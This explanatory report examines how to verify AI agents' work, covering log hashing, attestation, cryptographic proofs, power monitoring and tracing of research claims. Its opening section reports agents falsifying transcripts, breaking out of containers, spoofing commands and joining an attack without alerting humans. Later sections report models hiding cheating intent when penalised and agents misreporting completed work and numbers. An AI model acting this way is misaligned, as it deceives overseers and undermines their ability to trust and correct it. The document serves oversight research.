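Many agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer by a forbidden route, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents therefore developed ways to falsify the record, and eventually broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

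At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained false entries of this kind, and a hash chain would have preserved them all. Wijk and colleagues found only cases that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. They saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier entries.

OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use different logs or OpenAI did not count these cases. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. A regulator could ask OpenAI which logs it meant.

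### What the records settled

The records are good evidence that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Most seem to have been seeking information about the scorer. They often identified the attack as outside their task, and a handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

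The link between OpenAI's agents and the breach is the best-supported finding because it rests on matching records from two companies, and OpenAI could not have produced the match by editing its own logs. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

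Nobody has explained why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory before OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, so they could have changed or deleted messages, although the investigators thought this unlikely. The investigators also could not tell from the records they received how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine this too, work that could take weeks or months.

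Good records did not prevent the attack either. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and its staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. When they asked for a broader set of records in early August, OpenAI at first chose to continue without it. OpenAI assured them that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. Hashes deposited with an outside party as the agents worked would have given the investigators evidence beyond OpenAI's assurance.

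OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings. Their public account of OpenAI's failure also draws mostly on records that OpenAI supplied.

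### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of what the investigators learned about motives came from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning.

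A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and experiments show that it often does not. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

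Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as a record. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

A verifier should therefore treat an incriminating passage as a strong lead, and its absence as weak evidence of innocence. If the flood agent wrote that it would compare its method with an outdated forecast because the ministry's current one was too hard to beat, the ministry would know exactly what to check in the code. The ministry would have to check the code even without such a passage.

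OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, given how openly these agents reasoned, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Later models may be harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

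### The cost of keeping and reading everything

Storage is rarely the main expense. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Reading them took about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided the credits free. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

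An outside checker may also struggle to find an AI model whose safety filters allow the work. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off.

Full logs also create risks. The log of a government chatbot can contain citizens' medical or financial details, and an agent's log may contain passwords. For instance, agents copied Hugging Face credentials to the message board, which exposed them to every other agent that read it. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as how they train their models, and OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of its redactions. But a company can use the same justification to hide embarrassing facts, and a reader who sees only the redacted text cannot tell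 whether it has done so.

The ministry can reduce these risks without recording less. The operator could log everything, deposit the hashes at once, and keep the contents encrypted. An auditor bound to secrecy could then choose which entries to open and use Merkle proofs to confirm that they are the originals. If privacy law requires the operator to delete a personal detail, its hash can stay in the tree so that auditors can still check the other entries, though not the deleted one. The contract should require the operator to keep the records for as long as the decision matters, which for a flood wall means decades.

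## Proving which computation was run without revealing secrets

A deposited hash can show that a log hasn't changed since a certain date, but the log may still list a model that the operator never ran. Suppose a government tests a chatbot and then licenses it for its ministries. The company could later replace it with a cheaper model, and the officials who use it might not notice. The company could let the government check by handing over the weights, but anyone who copied them would have the company's main product. A government that wants to check a foreign rival's training run is even less likely to see the weights or the training data.

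*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into four parts. It covers only large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

| What the verifier must establish | How a developer could cheat | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran as declared | Test one model and serve another, or invent a training history | Re-running a sample, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs |
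| The declared models and data obey the rules | Declare a forbidden model and hope nobody tests it | Tests on computers that both sides guard |
| The declared data centres did nothing else | Train a second model at night | Attestation of every job, power and network monitoring |
| No large data centre is missing from the declaration | Build one in secret | Tracking chips, whistleblowers, intelligence services |

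Someone trying to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks. Even perfect proof of what one data centre ran gives a rival state little assurance if the developer also has an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues thought that methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, could start soonest. They expected those that rely on chips and sensors to remain open to evasion until researchers had solved a long list of problems. Few people are working on these problems. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide are working on them full-time and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Milton has an interest in stressing the shortage, because he runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops this technology, and wants the British government to invest in it.

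### Committing to the work and re-running a sample

The developer commits to a training run by saving a copy of the model at regular intervals and depositing a hash of each copy. It also deposits hashes of the code and of the data, in the order it was used. After the run, the verifier picks random segments to check. For each segment, the developer brings the saved model, code and data to a computer cluster that both sides guard. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the segment, and compares the result with the next saved copy. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the room.

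If 5% of a run's 1,000 stretches are false, the sampling formula for checking claims gives a 95% chance of catching at least one by re-running 59. The re-runs use about 6% of the computing power of the original run. But a developer that falsified a single stretch would escape 94% of the time, and one stretch may be enough to train on forbidden data. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might forge saved copies that pass the check without doing the declared training, so the verifier also needs tests for forgeries.

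A similar procedure can show whether the chatbot in use is the one that was tested. The evaluator records the hash of the model it tested, and the verifier later uses the model with that hash to regenerate a random sample of the public service's answers. The operator must not be able to choose which answers can be sampled. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for this purpose that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of all the traffic. The operator could still run hidden work inside, but would find it harder to get the results out unnoticed.

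### Why two honest computers disagree

A re-run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split each sum among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software, or the number of other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In training, each difference carries over into all the later updates.

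The verifier can remove some of this variation by using the same software and recording the random seeds. It can also feed the recorded answer back into the model and check, word by word, whether the model would have made each choice, so that an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Some disagreement usually remains, so the verifier must tolerate some differences, and someone can cheat by staying within that limit.

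Suppose machines running the same model disagree on 1% of words, and a cheaper, compressed copy of the model disagrees with the original on 3%. A verifier who checks 1,000 words drawn at random from many answers, and raises an alarm at 20 or more disagreements, will wrongly accuse an honest operator about 0.3% of the time and miss the compressed copy about 2% of the time. But if the operator uses the compressed copy for only one answer in ten, the overall disagreement rate falls to 1.2%, and the same test catches the substitution only about 2% of the time. To distinguish 1.2% from 1% with a 5% risk of error each way, the verifier would have to check about 30,000 words.

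### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the chip produces the evidence. The manufacturer builds in a private key and secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software hashes the model and signs a statement that the model with this hash, given this input, produced this output. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested model, without re-running anything. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This lets an evaluator test a developer's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions. The trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used this method with small models.

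Attestation can cause little slowdown, at least when it is used to monitor software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reports tests of a system that repeatedly checks AI agents running on a supercomputer. The system slowed the work by less than 5% in 14 of 16 configurations. With a check every second, the slowdown was 1.1% for ten agents and 4% for 500. Jobs that constantly read and write files slowed down more than those that mainly calculate. Running a large model inside encrypted chip memory is a different task, so these figures are a poor guide to how much that would slow the model.

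The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state may also distrust the chip's designer, particularly one in the rival country.

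In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but not for secrets that a great power would try hard to steal. For those he proposes combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The distinction is sensible. A ministry that worries about a supplier cutting corners could ask for attestation now, as long as the signature comes with the answers its staff receive. Otherwise the supplier could run the approved model on one attested machine and serve the ministry from another.

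### Zero-knowledge proofs and a quicker substitute

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data or having anyone repeat the calculation. The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the model with those weights produced that answer to the question asked. The verifier runs a short mathematical check and doesn't need to trust the chip or its maker.

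Making the proof takes the most computation, because every elementary step of the model's calculation needs computationally heavy cryptography. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead at a thousandfold or more. For Llama-2-7B, a small model by today's standards, they report 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. If a ministry's staff asked such a chatbot 10,000 questions a day, proving every answer would take about 45 machines running continuously. If the company first committed to all its answers and then proved only 59 that the ministry drew at random, one machine could finish in under six and a half hours.

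Other researchers are trying to speed up the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into its layers and proves each one separately, so that many machines can work at once. Each layer's proof takes up about 6.9 kilobytes, though the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

Anchuri and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee. The company commits to all the intermediate values of one answer with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one output value at random and asks for the values that feed into it. If the calculation is honest, each value *a*ⱼ satisfies

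*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where the *a*ᵢ are the values feeding into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The verifier checks this, picks one of the *a*ᵢ at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the question. Following a whole path matters because the values of two different models tend to diverge only in the later layers, so a check at one random point could easily land where they still agree.

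The company needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and the verifier needs 12.4 milliseconds to check. In exchange for this speed, the company must reveal a few of its model's internal values, and the verifier learns only that the company didn't run a substantially different model. The researchers tried several ways of forging the values and none worked, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a cleverer forgery. A model altered to misbehave only on rare requests might well pass, since it would act like the approved model on all other requests.

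Proofs about training are even harder. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the weights stay secret, while the proof makes public the model's design, a set of test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. This kind of proof can show that the committed model gets the claimed score on those texts, but it can't establish what other data the model was trained on.

### Power meters, sensors and inspectors

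A company can prove everything about its declared work and still train a second model on the same chips. An inspector can look for the extra work from outside by measuring the electricity the chips use, because every operation uses electricity and the operator can't tamper with a well-guarded meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing a cheat could hide from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If a declared operation can cost anywhere from *r*_low to *r*_high, the energy budget allows hidden work of at most

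[(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in overheads] / lowest cost of a hidden operation.

For example, if 100 declared operations could use between 1 and 1.4 joules each, the operator can run them at 1 joule each and claim they used 1.4. That frees 40 joules, enough for 80 hidden operations at half a joule each. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, this bound on hidden work came to 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule designed to deceive the meter still hid at least 41%. With every extra restriction the researchers considered, including re-running declared work under known conditions, the bound fell to 5.9%. If that held across a data centre of 100,000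 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 of them, which is large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition.

Fluctuations in a chip's supply current reveal more about its workload than its total energy use does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on sensor to record the current supplied to one H200 chip during permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the pattern departed from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and the detection rate of one fell to 43% against a disguise it hadn't seen.

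This is a strong result for one chip and a very small model. At the same rate of false alarms, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so the verifier would need a second way to sort them. The operator could also corrupt the reference recordings that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added ninety seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the program completely missed one form of disguised training. It still detected undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it only with undisguised training would have found nothing wrong. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to evade the program.

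### Data centres that nobody declared

All these methods start from a declared machine, so a government determined to cheat could run the forbidden work somewhere else. A verifier would have to find that site by other means.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and checking the location of a random sample. If 5,000 chips out of four million had gone to a secret site, about 2,400 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The owner would then have to present that chip, with an identity number that is hard to fake. But the sample has to come from a complete register, and millions of chips were sold before anyone kept one. A register of American chips would also miss those that China makes for itself.

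Satellite images, suppliers' records and spies could help fill the gaps. A developer can evade satellites by building underground or spreading the work over many small sites, but that involves more builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Large AI projects also need many staff who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, though such projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. More efficient methods also reduce the number of chips a violation requires, so Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to enforce a fixed limit forever. They see it as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

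### Verification between states

Nuclear arms control offers encouraging precedents. Milton notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets, and that the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint verification experiment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-evident cameras and compares buildings with their declared designs to look for hidden rooms. Inspectors could use both methods in data centres.

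The nuclear analogy is weaker for software. Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so an inventory would show nothing missing after a theft. The same chips can also run a hospital's chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Even in the nuclear field, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

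The United States and China have not agreed on anything like inspection. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention verification. In November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange could give them a common vocabulary, but it would not require either country to let the other check a result.

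Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before even the incident channel could work, both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on when to alert each other.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an attested log might show that an officer pressed a button before a strike, but not whether the officer had time to consider the machine's advice.

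Milton wants governments to hold joint verification experiments in 2027. American and Chinese engineers could begin with an openly available model on a few dozen chips. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to find it. Both sides would learn how often the methods fail against an opponent who adapts, without having to expose any secrets.

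## Tracing a research report's claims to its evidence

Proof that a certain program ran leaves open whether the report describes that program and its results correctly. If the ministry has the flood agent's report, code, data and log, it can compare them by asking five questions in order:

1. Does each cited source exist?
2. Does it support the sentence that cites it?
3. Does each number come from the run that the report names?
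4. Does the code do what the method section says?
5. Did the agent do all the work it claims to have done?

Software alone can answer most of the first question, while the last two usually need someone who understands the study. It makes sense to start with the first question, so that a bad report can be sent back before an expert spends a day on it. But a report with a perfect list of sources can still fail every later question.

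### Citations

To find out whether a source exists, the verifier looks up its identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and compares the title, authors and year on record with those in the report. The comparison is needed because a working link can lead to the wrong paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invented 35 of the 176 citations in its literature reviews about mental health. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented citations, and 21 of these led to real but unrelated papers. It invented 6% of its citations on major depression but 28% and 29% on two eating and body-image disorders, so finding few invented citations on one topic is weak evidence about another.

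*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, is a far larger audit. It covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Software compared each of the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, with the record under that identifier. An AI model set aside harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The software then searched four databases for the other mismatched references and counted a reference as fabricated only if it found it in none of them.

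It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, which is about one reference in 24,000. But the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries, from which Topaz and colleagues estimate that the software is right 91% of the time when it calls a reference fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 it flagged may be false alarms. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed. They also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, mostly websites, books and reports published outside journals. Government reports rely heavily on such sources, so a ministry that copied the method would have to check them another way. Topaz and colleagues also could not establish who or what invented the references. Practical Neurology lists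 the possible causes as careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers.

Invented sources have reached governments too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that Australia's employment department had paid it for a report on the welfare system. A university researcher had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The recommendations stayed the same, so they may have depended little on the sources. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents.

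A real source may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. The verifier has to find the relevant passage and check whether it makes the same claim under the same conditions. Suppose the flood agent writes that the new method works on mountain rivers and cites a study of mountain rivers fed only by rain. The study is relevant, but it doesn't show whether the method works on rivers fed by melting snow, and the overstatement could matter a great deal in a valley that floods when the snow melts.

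Agents are prone to this error partly because of how they search. Many search tools turn each text into a list of numbers and return the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this finds texts on the same subject, whichever side they take. A study showing that a treatment works and a study showing that it doesn't will both be close to the claim that it works, so an agent may cite either. The paper also mentions tests in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the system.

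*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that citing a real source that doesn't support the claim can distort clinical recommendations, just as citing an invented one can. These citations take much longer to find than invented ones, because somebody has to read the source. The ministry can have a person read the few sources the recommendation depends on and a random sample of the rest.

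### Numbers, code and unfinished work

For each important number, the verifier opens the output of the run that produced it and checks that the value there measures what the report says it measures.

A sentence can be wrong even when the number in it is correct. Rasheed and colleagues describe a study in which the AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The manuscript still presented this as an improvement in efficiency.

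The verifier checks the code by comparing the version that produced the result with the method section, statement by statement. In another study, the AI Scientist planned to repeat a test with the data split into different numbers of parts. It later edited the code so that the test effectively used only one of these splits, but the paper still described all of them.

To answer the last question, the verifier needs a list of everything the agent planned or claimed to do, to compare with the outputs. This list should come from the original plan. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had used the wrong list. The model had planned to test four mathematical functions in two settings each, but its launch script included them in only one setting. The model then wrote a program, based on the launch script, to check that it had finished. The program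 reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the model relied on this figure in its later reviews.

### The 135 papers

*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, is the broadest test so far of whether agents' papers hold up to such questions. Lee and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, worked with ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. Each scientist chose one or more of their own papers, proposed a follow-up that nobody was known to have published, and stated what a good follow-up would have to achieve. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find how much hardware noise a particular quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

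Nine agents attempted every problem. They received the original paper, its code and data, powerful computers and internet access. They had no time limit, and the researchers could restart an agent up to five times if it stopped early. The researchers also gave the agents the conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the log.

An agent's submission had to contain no fabricated or unverifiable claims (integrity), include everything needed to judge the work (completeness), and reach the standard the scientist had set (sufficiency). An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a rubric that the scientists had reviewed and edited.

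None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none reached the scientist's standard, and 114 failed on integrity, many for several reasons.

| Integrity failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims that the agent completed some work | 68 |
| The agent used the final test data while developing its method | 23 |
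| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the comparison method are wrong | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a good reason to have another judge check the ranking.

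No paper met all three conditions, partly because the grading was strict. Each paper had to satisfy every item in the rubric, about 79 in all. An agent that satisfied each item 99% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect paper on fewer than half of its attempts. If satisfying 90% of the items on scientific quality had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have reached the scientist's standard on four of the 15 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on three each.

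That excuse is weaker for integrity. A single false claim about what the agent did can make a study useless, and a ministry would be unlikely to accept a report because it passed 90% of its honesty checks. The six agents that never passed under the strict rule never passed under the 90% rule either.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions by hand to see how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent treated a weak check as proof that it had met a requirement, as Claude Fable 5 did. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote this down or carried on without fixing it. In 21, it cut the scope of the work without permission. An agent that openly reports a missed target at least tells the reader the truth. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in one study, where its method did worse than the original on all three materials it had not trained on.

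### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually had not made up the contradicted numbers in the 85 papers. The team, from Al-Ahliyya Amman University and Binghamton University, used the benchmark's public files but had no part in building the benchmark.

They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or other values that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source and judged 53 unsupported. Of these 53, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and they could not find the other six anywhere. Their sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After they corrected for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

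| What the paper reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| The proposed method's accuracy | The accuracy of the method it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| How many times more operations a quantum circuit needed | A line from a timer, in seconds |

Even the six missing numbers may not have been made up. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

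The two people who labelled the numbers were members of the research team, but they labelled 48 of them independently of each other and agreed on 94% of those. The benchmark covers only computational science, so the 81% might not hold for economics or medicine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical integrity failure is misattribution, and that better record-keeping is the remedy. Their evidence is good for numbers, but they did not label statements such as "we repeated the experiment ten times", and the AI judge found false claims of completed work in half of the papers. The judge's notes suggest that many of these claims were nearly true, such as a paper that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. A ministry might accept such a small discrepancy, but it would still have to find out whether the missing run had gone badly.

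### A checker that reads the labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried the obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for every number in the report. The search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so a search will normally find it.

The files are also so large that a search will often match a reported number to an unrelated value. If they contain 100,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 will round to any given number with three decimals. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, and the search still found 88% of the altered numbers.

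Their own checker compares words as well as values. It first collects the words around each reported number or, for a number in a table, the row and column names and the caption. It then searches the files that the agent's programs wrote for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Each value it finds has a label, and the checker scores how well the label fits the words around the number. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the label,

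score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| counts the words they share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in the two sets together. The score is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Next, the checker repeats the scoring for ten neighbouring values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every neighbour. The comparison with neighbours guards against coincidence, and it reduced the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

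In one of the papers, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best-matching label was for a training setting and scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 84% to 97%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the passing score before they labelled any numbers, so they could not have tuned it to the labels.

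The checker can still match a number to the wrong result when the labels are similar. Suppose the flood report gives 12% as the average peak error for all rivers, but the true average is 7% and the 12% belongs to the third river alone. The words around the number in the report are "average peak error new method", and the label on the third river's result is "new method peak error river 3". These phrases have five and six words and share four, which gives a score of 4 / (√5 × √6), or 0.73. The checker could easily certify the number, so a person would have to notice that it covers only one river.

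### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified only 23% of the reported results, after correction for how the sample was drawn. The other 77% are not necessarily false. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable. At those rates, the checker would certify about 23 numbers in a report with 100, and about 44 to 55 of the remaining 77 would also be traceable.

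The tracing method can fail to match correct numbers to their evidence for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports five results at once, too many of its words aren't specific to any one of them. In a large grid of similar results, neighbouring values have almost identical labels. Sometimes a log line happens to match better than the right entry.

An AI model can help with the remaining numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, 52 passed both the model and the checker, and 51 of those were traceable. The ministry could therefore accept the numbers that pass both, use the model's answers to sort the rest, and have people check the important ones.

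Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. The others were mostly too large for it to process.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity, of 15 | Integrity items satisfied | Numbers the checker certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.8% |
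| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 16.7% |

The checker uses no AI model, so its results are useful evidence that the two OpenAI agents' lead is real and not just an OpenAI judge's bias toward them, though the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers. The number of passes is less certain than the ranking, since a second AI judge passed 12 of 30 papers, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

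Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception. The AI judge rated its integrity about as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker could certify few of its numbers. The judge's rubric had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so the judge looked mainly at the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results properly and reports the others carelessly, though they haven't labelled enough of its papers to be sure. If they are right, a ministry that checked only the headline numbers would overrate the report as a whole.

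### Reports built for tracing

Most of this work would be unnecessary if agents recorded the evidence for each claim as they wrote. The simplest step is to have software copy every number into the report from a clearly labelled results file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would remove most of the misattribution they saw. The ministry could require it in the contract.

Rasheed and colleagues propose that a research agent build a graph that connects each claim to the sources and reasoning steps behind it and marks whether each source supports or contradicts the claim. The PROV standard records which program produced a file but not, by itself, why a passage supports a conclusion. The researchers define four measures for such a graph.

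| Measure | Definition | Invented result for the flood report |
|---|---|---|
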